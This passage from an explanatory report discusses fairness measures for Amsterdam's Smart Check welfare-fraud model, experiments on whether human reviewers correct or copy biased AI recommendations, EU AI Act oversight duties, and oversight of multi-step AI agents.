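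An organisation that accepts small gaps has more options. If the better model caught 60 per cent of the non-Dutch cases and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants, no gap in the table would exceed 5 points. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found many ways to keep gaps in false positive rates, false discovery rates and the share of missed cases within 5 points when base rates differed by less than 20 points. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet their conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The two results are compatible because, with a tolerance of 5 points, base rates that differ by 13 points can count as nearly equal.

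Bell and colleagues then searched five real datasets for selections of people that met the tolerance without making the model less precise, and they usually found some. They found none for a German test in Ukrainian schools, where the base rates were 27 per cent for rural pupils and 9 per cent for urban ones. They also found none for the Ukrainian-language test, even though the base rates for boys and girls differed by only 6 points, because near-equality is harder to achieve when base rates are low. Their search used the true outcomes to pick people, so it shows that a suitable model is mathematically possible but not whether anyone could build one from what is known beforehand.

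Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, offer a practical method for adjusting a finished model's outputs so that three supposedly incompatible measures all move closer to equality between groups. In their experiments, the method reduced performance only slightly.

When an office keeps its model and only moves the cut-offs, narrowing one gap between groups can widen another. Non-Dutch applicants had the higher false positive rate, and raising their cut-off would normally lower it. It would also lower their false discovery rate, which was already below the Dutch one, so the gap in false positive rates would shrink while the gap in false discovery rates grew. To close both gaps, a city needs better information about applicants or a better model.

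### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. Investigating someone without cause does harm, and the city wanted groups to share that harm equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measured the efficiency of the model's predictions and missed the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

This is a good reason to count wrongly flagged people, but it leaves open which total to divide that count by. The false positive share divides it by the whole group, including people whose applications deserved a check. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged 13.70 per cent of each group, the city would have reached its target. But a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have faced a 34 per cent risk of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant.

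The city's data scientists had made a different choice for an earlier model, which helped staff prioritise reports of illegal holiday rentals. In a blog series from the City of Amsterdam, they reason that an investigation is a burden and should happen only when necessary. If neighbours report two residents and neither has broken the rules, both should have the same chance of a visit, which means the false positive rate should be equal across groups. They accepted a ratio between groups of 0.8 to 1.25, adapted from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law. By that standard, the first Smart Check fails clearly on the false positive rate (a ratio of 1.70) and narrowly on the false positive share (1.29), and passes on the false discovery rate (0.84).

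### Reweighting and the pilot

The first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city set out to correct only the difference by nationality. It reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others as the model learned. Among cases that had deserved investigation, the city gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. Characteristics common among non-Western applicants therefore became weaker signs that a case deserved investigation.

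In the city's tests, this almost removed the difference in the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had not noticed because it did not include whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

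Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that even if the model treated migrants as a whole fairly, it could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Bell and colleagues show that the largest difference in base rates between such combined groups is at least as large as the difference between the broader groups, and usually larger, so near-equality gets harder to achieve as the list of groups grows.

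The city also ran its test on its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before adopting a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

The city piloted Smart Check in 2023 despite an objection from the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. In November 2023 the city announced that it was stopping Smart Check. It went back to the caseworkers, whose bias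 it had measured but not systematically corrected.

### A bad cut-off and an unfair model

The pilot had two faults that need different repairs. One was that Smart Check flagged too many people overall. More than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. A model trained on such data will overestimate how many applications deserve investigation, so the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for the applications it was used on in practice. With the first version's error rates for Dutch applicants, about 40 per cent of flags would be wrong if 47 per cent of applications deserved investigation, but 89 per cent would be wrong if only 7 per cent did. Raising the cut-off would have been an easy repair.

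The other fault was that the mistakes were unevenly distributed. If, for example, the model wrongly flagged 22 per cent of women and 18 per cent of men, and a higher cut-off halved those rates to 11 and 9 per cent, half as many people would face a needless investigation. But the model would still wrongly flag women about 22 per cent more often than men. In practice the ratio could rise or fall, because women's and men's scores may be distributed differently. The city would have had to set the cut-off and then measure each group's error rate again. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about twelve more months to test and refine the model.

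Nobody has explained why the bias reversed, and part of the reversal could have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11 per cent of them and 9 per cent of the men, chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. If the rates were 22 and 18 per cent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. Neither calculation shows that Smart Check was unbiased, but a city that plans to stop or continue a pilot because of such a gap should work out beforehand how many applications it needs to distinguish bias from chance.

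The audit also has limits. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European data protection law stopped the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their code to officials, who ran it and returned only totals. The journalists saw no sign that the figures had been altered but could not rule it out. More worryingly, the city could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from its earlier bias report by more than rounding can explain. The choice of split can greatly affect fairness results. In the holiday-rental project, according to the City of Amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, splitting the data differently reduced the average distance from equal false positive rates from 0.40 to 0.16.

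All the error measures also depend on whether the labels are right. If staff had wrongly judged non-Dutch applications more harshly, the base rates of 47 and 60 per cent would partly reflect that prejudice, and the measures would count some wrongful flags as correct. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which equalising base rates in the data seemed to produce parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10 per cent remained when they used data from an audit study instead.

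### Changing the decision instead of the measure

Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the search for the right measure is too narrow. Green calls the usual approach "formal" because it considers only whether the procedure treats people equally at the moment of decision. Decisions that meet this standard perfectly can still be unjust. For example, a risk score that predicted reoffending without error would satisfy the conditions of both theorems. But if past discrimination has left Black Americans in circumstances that make crime more likely, judges who followed the score would still jail a larger share of Black defendants before trial.

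Green's alternative is to ask first whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision worsens it. If neither is true, the ordinary measures are appropriate. Otherwise, reformers should try to reduce the difference before the decision (the relational response) or reduce the harm the decision causes (the structural response). They should consider whether an algorithm would help only after that. In pretrial justice, the structural response includes detaining fewer people whatever their score. Green cites several US jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no rise in reoffending.

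For a welfare office, the relational response might mean simplifying the form or helping people fill it in, so that fewer recent immigrants make mistakes. As base rates get closer, p/(1−p) becomes more similar across groups and the conflict between the measures shrinks. The structural response might replace the home visit with a phone call that lets the applicant correct an error while payments continue. The false positive rates would still differ between groups, but a false positive would lead to an unnecessary phone call. De Zwart suggested instead using an algorithm to search for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

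Changing the decision in this way seems better than refining a harmful one, and an organisation should consider it before choosing a measure. But "escape" is somewhat too strong a word. Inequality in education or income will take decades to reduce, and the office has applications to process now. Some of the consequences are also outside its control. A spokesperson for Amsterdam said that the national welfare system obliges municipalities to punish people. If the office offers help instead of checks, it may not have enough for everyone, and would then still have to decide which group's needs to overlook more often.

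Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling in policing, social security and migration has systematically led to human rights violations. If that is true of a particular system, it should be abandoned, even if it has a smaller gap between groups. But people would then make the selections, and those made by Amsterdam's caseworkers also showed a gap.

### Whether a model can be fair at all

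Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, objects on different grounds, and argues that fairness belongs to the whole process by which an organisation treats people, so it is a mistake to look for it in the statistics of one component. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants, white defendants gained more than Black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban ones. Within a county, both groups saw similar increases in release. No test of the scoring model alone would have predicted the statewide gap.

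A model can also pass a fairness test without being useful. If Amsterdam had flagged 40 per cent of applications by lottery, the share flagged, the false positive rate and the true positive rate would all have been 40 per cent in each group. Narayanan suspects that some hiring software is little better than a lottery. One video tool gave the same applicant a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Suppliers advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no supplier that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance.

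Narayanan would use the measures as diagnostics to detect possible problems, but never as targets for a model to meet. The larger questions are whether people can appeal, where to put the cut-off, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, wondered whether the city could have hired more people to contact residents in person.

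Smart Check shows why it is useful to distinguish a diagnostic from a target. The reweighted model met its target in the tests but missed it in the pilot, and the same measure, used as a diagnostic, exposed the failure. Narayanan's objection is less convincing as a reason to stop comparing measures. The city would not have known about its caseworkers' bias without a measure, and a diagnostic applied to the wrong people will produce misleadingly reassuring results.

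### What a measure still has to settle

Even if Green and Narayanan are both right and the office has simplified its forms, softened its checks and introduced appeals, it will still make mistakes, and these will still fall on some groups more than others. The office has to decide which mistakes to count, among which people, and how large a gap between groups should make it stop or investigate. It also has to apply the same measure to whatever would replace the model. When Amsterdam's officials stopped Smart Check, they compared it with a standard of no discrimination, but the alternative for applicants was assessment by a caseworker.

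These questions are hard to answer in the abstract. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials discover what they value by choosing between specific policies. An office could therefore compare several possible models in a table like Amsterdam's, with numbers of people instead of percentages, and ask which results it would be prepared to defend. The table would need to include more than one measure of fairness, because a single measure would hide the choice between them.

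*The Fairness Handbook*, from the City of Amsterdam, starts in a sensible place. It first asks which groups a system might harm and how, and only then uses a decision tree to pick a measure. The following questions do the same for the measures discussed here:

| Question about the harm | If yes, compare |
|---|---|
| Does selection itself help or hurt people, even when it is correct? | Share selected |
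| Does the harm fall on individuals who have done nothing to deserve it? | False positive rate |
| Is the worry how much needless investigation a whole community has to bear? | False positive share |
| Will somebody treat the flag as evidence against the person? | False discovery rate |
| Does selection bring help, so that the harm lies in missing someone who needs it? | Share of true cases missed |
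| Might the labels themselves be prejudiced? | Share selected, plus results from a random sample that staff check independently |

The bank was right to compare refusals among creditworthy applicants, because the harm in its case is a wrongful refusal. That measure is a false positive rate if the model flags people as likely to default. The same measure seems a better choice for Smart Check than the false positive share, because the city wanted to protect people with nothing to investigate. But investigators might also have treated the flags as evidence, which is a reason to watch the false discovery rate. An office that answers yes to both questions has to say before the pilot how much inequality on one measure it will accept to reduce inequality on the other.

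## Testing whether human oversight makes decisions fairer

After deciding which mistakes to count, an organisation still needs a way to catch them, and most rely on a human reviewer. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21 per cent of companies reject job applicants without human review. Researchers have begun to test the assumption that reviewers make decisions better, or at least fairer.

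### What a reviewer must be able to do

Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office must approve each flag before an investigation begins. To improve on the model, the caseworker has to notice when a flag looks wrong, for instance because the model counted a one-off gift as income, and know whether the application still deserves an investigation. The caseworker also needs the authority and time to act. Someone with thirty seconds per file, or with a manager who queries every override, will mostly approve the flags. The overrides must be no more biased than the flags they replace, and Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, were themselves biased.

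A reviewer can also do harm by overturning correct recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 are wrong. Reviewers correct 30 of these but overturn 45 of the 900 correct ones. The number of errors rises to 100 − 30 + 45 = 115. A manager who looked only at the 30 corrected mistakes would conclude that the review was working.

For yes-or-no decisions, oversight reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Here only 30 of 75 were. This threshold is harder to meet when the system is more accurate. If the system made only 20 errors in 1,000 decisions and reviewers corrected and created errors at the same rates as before, they would correct 6 errors and create 49, raising the total to 63. If it made 300 errors, they would correct 90 and create 35, reducing the total to 245.

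Human review can reduce the total number of errors but make decisions less fair by leaving one group with more errors than another. Suppose the system is wrong about 50 of 500 people in each of two groups. Reviewers correct 40 errors in group A and 10 in group B, but also overturn 10 correct recommendations in each. The total falls from 100 errors to 70, but group A now has 20 and group B still has 50.

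### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the final results. The team first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

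About a third of the professionals chose without help. The others saw grades from one of two models, both of which used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it gave higher grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. DUO's rule shows that leaving them out does not guarantee equal results. The researchers told these professionals which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

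Even when a model preferred one applicant as strongly as it could, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a coin toss. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Following either would have paid better:

| Average result | No AI | Discriminatory AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: repayment on a loan of 100, professionals' choices | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
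| Lending: if they had followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums, professionals' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: if they had followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

The models were trained on the same 528 applicants, so the table probably exaggerates their advantage. But the professionals, who had the authority to override, did not choose significantly better than random selection would have.

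The discriminatory AI made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among Italian professionals, who had not been biased against Italians when they chose alone. The fair AI did not remove the German professionals' existing bias against Italians.

The results for gender are less clear. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. According to the final report's summary, the discriminatory AI introduced a bias against women. In the detailed results, however, both AIs reduced the bias against men, and the discriminatory one reversed it only among male professionals. The detailed results seem more reliable because they separate male and female professionals' choices. They also show how two biases can partly cancel out. A model that favours men can make the totals more equal when its users favour women, but the same model would worsen the bias in an office whose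 staff already favour men.

In an earlier account of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2024), the research centre's own policy team, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". In an earlier conference paper on the same data, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues diagnosed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice that would have helped. They saw no automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one should not. According to the final report, the professionals did ignore most of the advice, but the discriminatory part of it still influenced them.

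The professionals' own reports did not reveal any of this. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, and users of the two models rated them as equally fair despite the warning. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants and found that they generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms. The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and a way to learn whether their decisions had turned out well.

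### CV screeners who copied the bias

Wilson and colleagues found almost the opposite. They recruited 575 people online in the United States and got usable data from 528. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. Separate raters had judged the work histories of these four to be about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control how biased these were and in whose favour.

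Participants showed no significant preference between white and non-white candidates when they saw no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, participants favoured white candidates in about 90 per cent of trials. When it recommended only non-white candidates, participants favoured them about as often. The researchers also tested a milder bias, modelled on how real language models rank CVs. For high-status jobs, these recommendations favoured white candidates 74 per cent of the time, and participants did so 75 per cent of the time.

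The effect is smaller than the figure of 90 per cent suggests. Participants had to choose three of four qualified candidates, so "favouring" a group means choosing two from it and one from the other. A group favoured in 90 per cent of trials gets about 63 per cent of the interviews instead of half. This is still a large effect for candidates of equal merit, and close to the design's maximum of 67 per cent.

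Even participants who considered the AI's recommendations poor were influenced by them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants became much less likely to favour white candidates. Some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that employers use in bias training, before reading the CVs. Taking the test seemed to increase choices that went against stereotypes by about 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

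### Does explaining the model's bias help?

Showing reviewers a model's bias might keep them from copying it. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 US adults who decided whether to grant parole. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the model was, against which group, and how much each factor contributed.

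The study measured the gap between a participant's accuracy for male and female candidates, and likewise for Black and white ones. These gaps shrank as participants got more help, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer. But the number of decisions also doubled each time, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. Someone who makes eight decisions judges only four candidates from each group, so one extra mistake moves the gap by 25 points. The last column below gives the average gap to expect from unbiased people who are right 60 per cent of the time, which is about how accurate the participants were:

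| Condition | Decisions | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 24.5 | 26.6 | about 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 17.2 | 16.7 | about 19 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.0 | 11.1 | about 14 |

Chance could therefore account for the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study showed no significant effect from the unequal numbers. That result is hard to reconcile with these figures. Comparing equal numbers of decisions from each condition would help settle this.

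The other results are also modest. Overall accuracy was about 60 per cent in every condition. The share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45 to 63 per cent, but the starting figure is oddly low. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who is right 60 per cent of the time overall must be right about more than half of the people they refuse. The average may have been pulled down by participants who refused nobody, an outcome that is more likely with only eight decisions. Participants agreed with the AI 59 per cent of the time without the chart and 57 per cent with it, which was not a significant difference. They also found the system harder to use with the chart, and identified the direction of the bias correctly only 60 per cent of the time.

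### Why the experiments may disagree

Whether people follow an AI's recommendation probably depends partly on how good the alternatives are. In the CV experiment the candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI break the tie. The European professionals chose between applicants who differed in education, income and interview score. They had stated their preferences about these beforehand, so they had their own reasons to weigh against the AI's. The parole recommendations were right exactly half the time by design, so participants had little reason to follow them.

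The participants also knew different things. The European professionals had read a warning about discrimination, while the CV screeners believed the researchers wanted to compare AI recommendations with human ones. Only the professionals' pay depended on the result. Any of these differences could explain why one group followed the advice closely and the other barely at all. No experiment varied them one at a time, so nobody knows which matters most.

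An employer therefore cannot look up how often its own recruiters will follow a biased system. It should also be wary of assuming that they will detect the bias, because the European professionals followed a model labelled as discriminatory just as often as one labelled as fair. The evidence on how a fair system affects people is more hopeful. Gaudeul and colleagues cite field experiments on recruitment in which AI helped to close a gender gap, partly by correcting evaluators' beliefs. In those experiments the AI improved the humans' decisions, which is the reverse of what oversight is supposed to do.

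### When review makes a decision harder to explain

Human oversight can also conflict with transparency. Suppose a reviewer at the bank refuses an applicant whom the scorecard would have accepted, and records only "refused after review". The applicant cannot learn what counted against her. An auditor looking for bias could rerun the scorecard on ten thousand old files, but cannot have the reviewer decide them all again.

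The bank can require reviewers to write down their reasons. If only overrides need a reason, accepting the recommendation becomes the quickest way to finish a file, which encourages automation bias. The bank could avoid this by also requiring reasons for a random sample of accepted recommendations. The professionals in the European experiment described their own reliance on AI poorly, so a written reason may still not be the real one. An auditor should therefore compare reasons across files. If reviewers cite "unstable income" when they refuse self-employed women but approve self-employed men with the same income, the stated reason does not explain the decisions.

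### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

Even if careful testing confirmed that the reviewers raised errors from 100 to 115, the bank might have reasons to keep them. A model cannot be held accountable for a refusal, and people may reasonably want a decision about their home or income to come from someone who can. Some also find it degrading when nobody has considered their case, even if the result is correct. EU data protection law reflects this concern by giving people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

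A person can also consider an objection that nobody anticipated. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, gives the examples of a loan applicant whose income has changed because of parental benefits and one who can offer property as security. A model without a field for these facts cannot take them into account, even if it is accurate on average.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) suggest in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU AI Act may reflect a choice of this kind, to tolerate occasional human error so that humans keep control of decisions. This position is respectable, but the people affected by the 15 extra errors in the example bear the consequences, and they might not think the trade-off worthwhile. Those who defend oversight on these grounds should say how many extra errors they would accept, and in which kinds of case.

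The argument also requires real oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly arranged oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research suggesting that people do not necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm, because the responsibility seems to lie with whoever told them to use it.

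If the aim is to give people a hearing, reviewing every file is a poor way to do it. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each of 1,000 files works for just over eight hours without giving anyone a hearing. In the same time, the reviewer could speak with 25 people for twenty minutes each. This suggests having a reviewer whom people can reach when they object and who has the power to change the result.

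### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for human oversight, starting in December 2027 for hiring and credit. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of their own possible automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They also point out that deployers control some causes of automation bias, including tiredness, workload and the organisation of the work. But the Act explicitly gives the duty to enable awareness of the bias only to the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. A provider might technically comply by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should not be enough,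 since Article 14 demands effective oversight, and that deployers should share the duty where they control the causes.

Enforcement would be difficult either way, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision does not prove that the reviewer lacked it. Researchers detect automation bias by running experiments with many decisions, which a court could hardly do for each case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions that reviewers received or the time stamps on their decisions. Time stamps could show, for example, that a reviewer approved 200 files in an hour, which is probably too fast to check each one properly.

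Proving bias also requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But inviting one more woman would remove the gap, and an overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair. The provider's threshold also does not bind the overseer, who has to apply EU discrimination law, which relies more on context than on a fixed number.

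The Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, which is a further problem if the European experiment is a good guide. Professionals who reject nearly half of a system's strongest recommendations do not obviously need a warning against trusting it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can lead people to overcorrect. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also finds many common assumptions about how people monitor such systems overly optimistic. A deployer would do better to find out whether its reviewers trust the system too much or too little before training them.

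### Testing the reviewers

One way to test human oversight is to mix files with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work. Wilson and colleagues' experiment included a similar check, an unqualified candidate whom the AI never recommended. Participants still picked that candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials, or 15 per cent. The researchers excluded these trials from their analysis as careless, but an employer would want to know about them.

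The test files should include some wrong recommendations, to see whether reviewers catch them, and some right ones, to see whether reviewers leave them alone. They should also include pairs that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership. The office must make sure that no test file leads to a real investigation and that reviewers cannot easily recognise the files. Twenty planted errors are too few to judge one reviewer, but results pooled across reviewers can help to judge the oversight arrangement. If one reviewer catches 6 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 per cent. If ten reviewers together catch 60 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 24 to 36 per cent.

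Test files work best where the right answer is clear. For the rest, an employer can compare overrides by group, provided it records their direction. Here reviewers override the software equally often for both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Software recommends an interview | 200 | 200 |
| Reviewers add | 30 | 10 |
| Reviewers remove | 10 | 30 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
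| Final interviews | 220 | 180 |

The reviewers turned equal recommendations into a gap of 40 interviews, even though they overrode the software equally often for both groups. They may be biased, or they may have corrected software that underrated group A, so the employer should examine the 80 overrides. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which the professionals in the experiment did not have.

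Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers, much like the caseworker and the supervisor in the benefits office. One person corrects individual outputs in real time. Another monitors the totals, where a pattern like this one shows up, and can retrain the model or change the workflow. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. For each layer, an organisation asks whether the overseers have the right information, can identify the important parts and interpret them correctly, and are able to intervene and have a workable way to do so. When the researchers filled in their template for a hiring system, they found that the two designated overseers might each leave the problem to the other. They tried the template in four fields to see whether it was practical. These trials are useful, but they do not show that organisations using the template make fairer decisions.

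### Loosening oversight in stages

An organisation can also begin with close oversight and relax it as evidence accumulates. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system prescribe only from a short list of treatments for mild skin conditions. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the prescriptions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

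This puts the most intensive checking where uncertainty is greatest, and the short list of treatments limits the damage from a mistake. But even if 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 500 without an error, the limit is about 0.6 per cent. For a group that makes up a tenth of patients, the first stage includes only ten people, and ten prescriptions without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26 per cent.

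These figures also assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only 30 per cent, as the reviewers did in the opening example, then finding none in 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10 per cent. A benefits office that copied this design should therefore plant test files in the first stage. It should relax checking at each step only if the results justify it, and those results should include enough cases from each group it is worried about. It should also decide in advance what would make it return to full checking.

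### When an agent acts before anyone looks

In the cases discussed so far, the reviewer had one recommendation to accept or reject. An AI agent may take many steps before it makes a recommendation. In a benefits office, it might search a register, match the applicant to a record, read bank statements, write to an employer, calculate an income and draft a decision. If each of 20 steps is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 will be right only about 82 per cent of the time.

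The errors are also harder to see. If the agent matches an applicant to someone else with the same name, every later step may be correct given the wrong record, and the reviewer receives a consistent file. Such mismatches could easily affect groups unequally, since some communities share a small number of surnames. An override may also come too late, because rejecting the draft decision does not take back a letter already sent to an employer asking about suspected fraud.

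Approving every step is unrealistic because fifty applications a day with 20 steps each would require 1,000 approvals, which would probably lead to the quick, inattentive review that oversight was supposed to avoid. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact. It seems more sensible to stop the agent for approval before steps that are hard to reverse, such as contacting a third party or suspending a payment, and let it continue through steps that only read or calculate.

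For the rest, reviewers need a record they can trace back. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes an auditable chain from the source data to the final action and its effects, with a separate entry whenever one agent hands work to another. A reviewer could then trace a wrong income figure to the mistaken match. But the record helps only if reviewers check it, and the experiments on hiring, lending and parole all tested people who judged a single recommendation. An office that uses agents should plant errors in early steps as well as in the final draft, and measure how often its reviewers find them.

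## Weighing the values by reasons and by numbers

Better measures and better-tested reviewers reduce some conflicts. But the benefits office must still decide how much to reveal about its warning signs, and the bank must choose between a scorecard its clerks can explain and a complex model that wrongly refuses fewer people with short credit histories. Philosophers and lawyers have worked out ways to reason about such choices, and some have tried to calculate the answer.

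### Turning a principle into a rule

Specification means making a general principle more precise so that it gives an answer for a kind of case. The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed it in 1990 as an alternative to weighing principles by intuition, and Beauchamp and Childress adopted it in later editions of their textbook. In *Compassionate Principlism*, Braus (2024) quotes one of their examples, which turns respect for autonomy into a rule that doctors should follow the instructions a patient gave while still competent.

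Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out Richardson's definition of specification. Anyone who fully complies with the specified rule must thereby comply with the original principle. The rule must add substance, such as who has to do what, when, how and for whom. These additions must be relevant to the principle, so that nobody can attach an unrelated demand to it.

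For decisions to investigate, "be transparent" might become a rule that requires the benefits office to tell applicants in plain language, within a week of closing an investigation, which entries in their file led to it and how to correct them. The rule might also require the office to give an independent auditor the full list of warning signs every year, with results for each group.

This rule removes several disputes. Staff no longer have to argue about whether transparency means publishing the software's code, which few applicants could use. Honest applicants can correct their files, and the auditor can look for bias. The letter arrives after the investigation, too late to help dishonest applicants get through it.

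But some of the conflict remains. Journalists and researchers still can't see the list. Someone who applies again next year will know what triggered the last check, and a few hundred applicants who shared their letters online could probably reconstruct much of the list.

Their exclusion creates a problem for Richardson's definition. If "be transparent" meant openness to the public, the office could follow the rule and still violate the principle. If it meant openness only to applicants and auditors, the rule is consistent with the principle, but somebody had to decide that the public's claim mattered less. Furlan makes the general point that a specified norm cannot both satisfy the original norm and change its content. Furlan also reports the objection that specification depends on earlier decisions about which principle has priority. *Principlism's Balancing Act*, a 2020 critique, argues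 that specification and balancing both need a theory of what is good for people, which Beauchamp and Childress do not provide.

The objection seems right in this case, because the office weighed the values when it drafted the rule. Weighing them then is still an improvement, since the office did it once, in writing, before it knew which applicants would gain or lose, and can now treat similar applicants alike.

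Furlan's main argument is that no finite set of rules could capture everything that matters morally, because circumstances can combine in endless ways. Suppose the entry that led to an investigation was a tip from an applicant's former partner, who would be in danger if the applicant found out. The office's rule requires disclosure, but its drafters didn't have this case in mind. Furlan's argument is a serious objection to the hope for a complete moral code, but the office needs only a rule that works for most files and a person with authority to make exceptions.

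### Conditions for overriding a principle

When specified rules still conflict, Beauchamp and Childress turn to balancing, which means judging which of two conflicting principles has more weight in a case. They set six conditions for overriding a principle, and *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* applies them to AI. If the bank wanted to give up its explanations in order to use the complex model, it could ask:

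| Condition | Question for the bank |
|---|---|
| There are stronger reasons for the value that prevails | Why do fewer wrongful refusals matter more than explanations? |
| The purpose is realistic | Does the complex model still make fewer mistakes on new applicants? |
| No alternative is morally preferable | Would one or two extra factors in the scorecard achieve most of the gain? |
| The infringement is as small as possible | Could the bank use the complex model only for applicants with short histories? |
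| The bank minimises the negative effects | Can a refused applicant ask a clerk to reconsider? |
| The bank treats those affected impartially | Would it accept the same loss for its wealthiest customers? |

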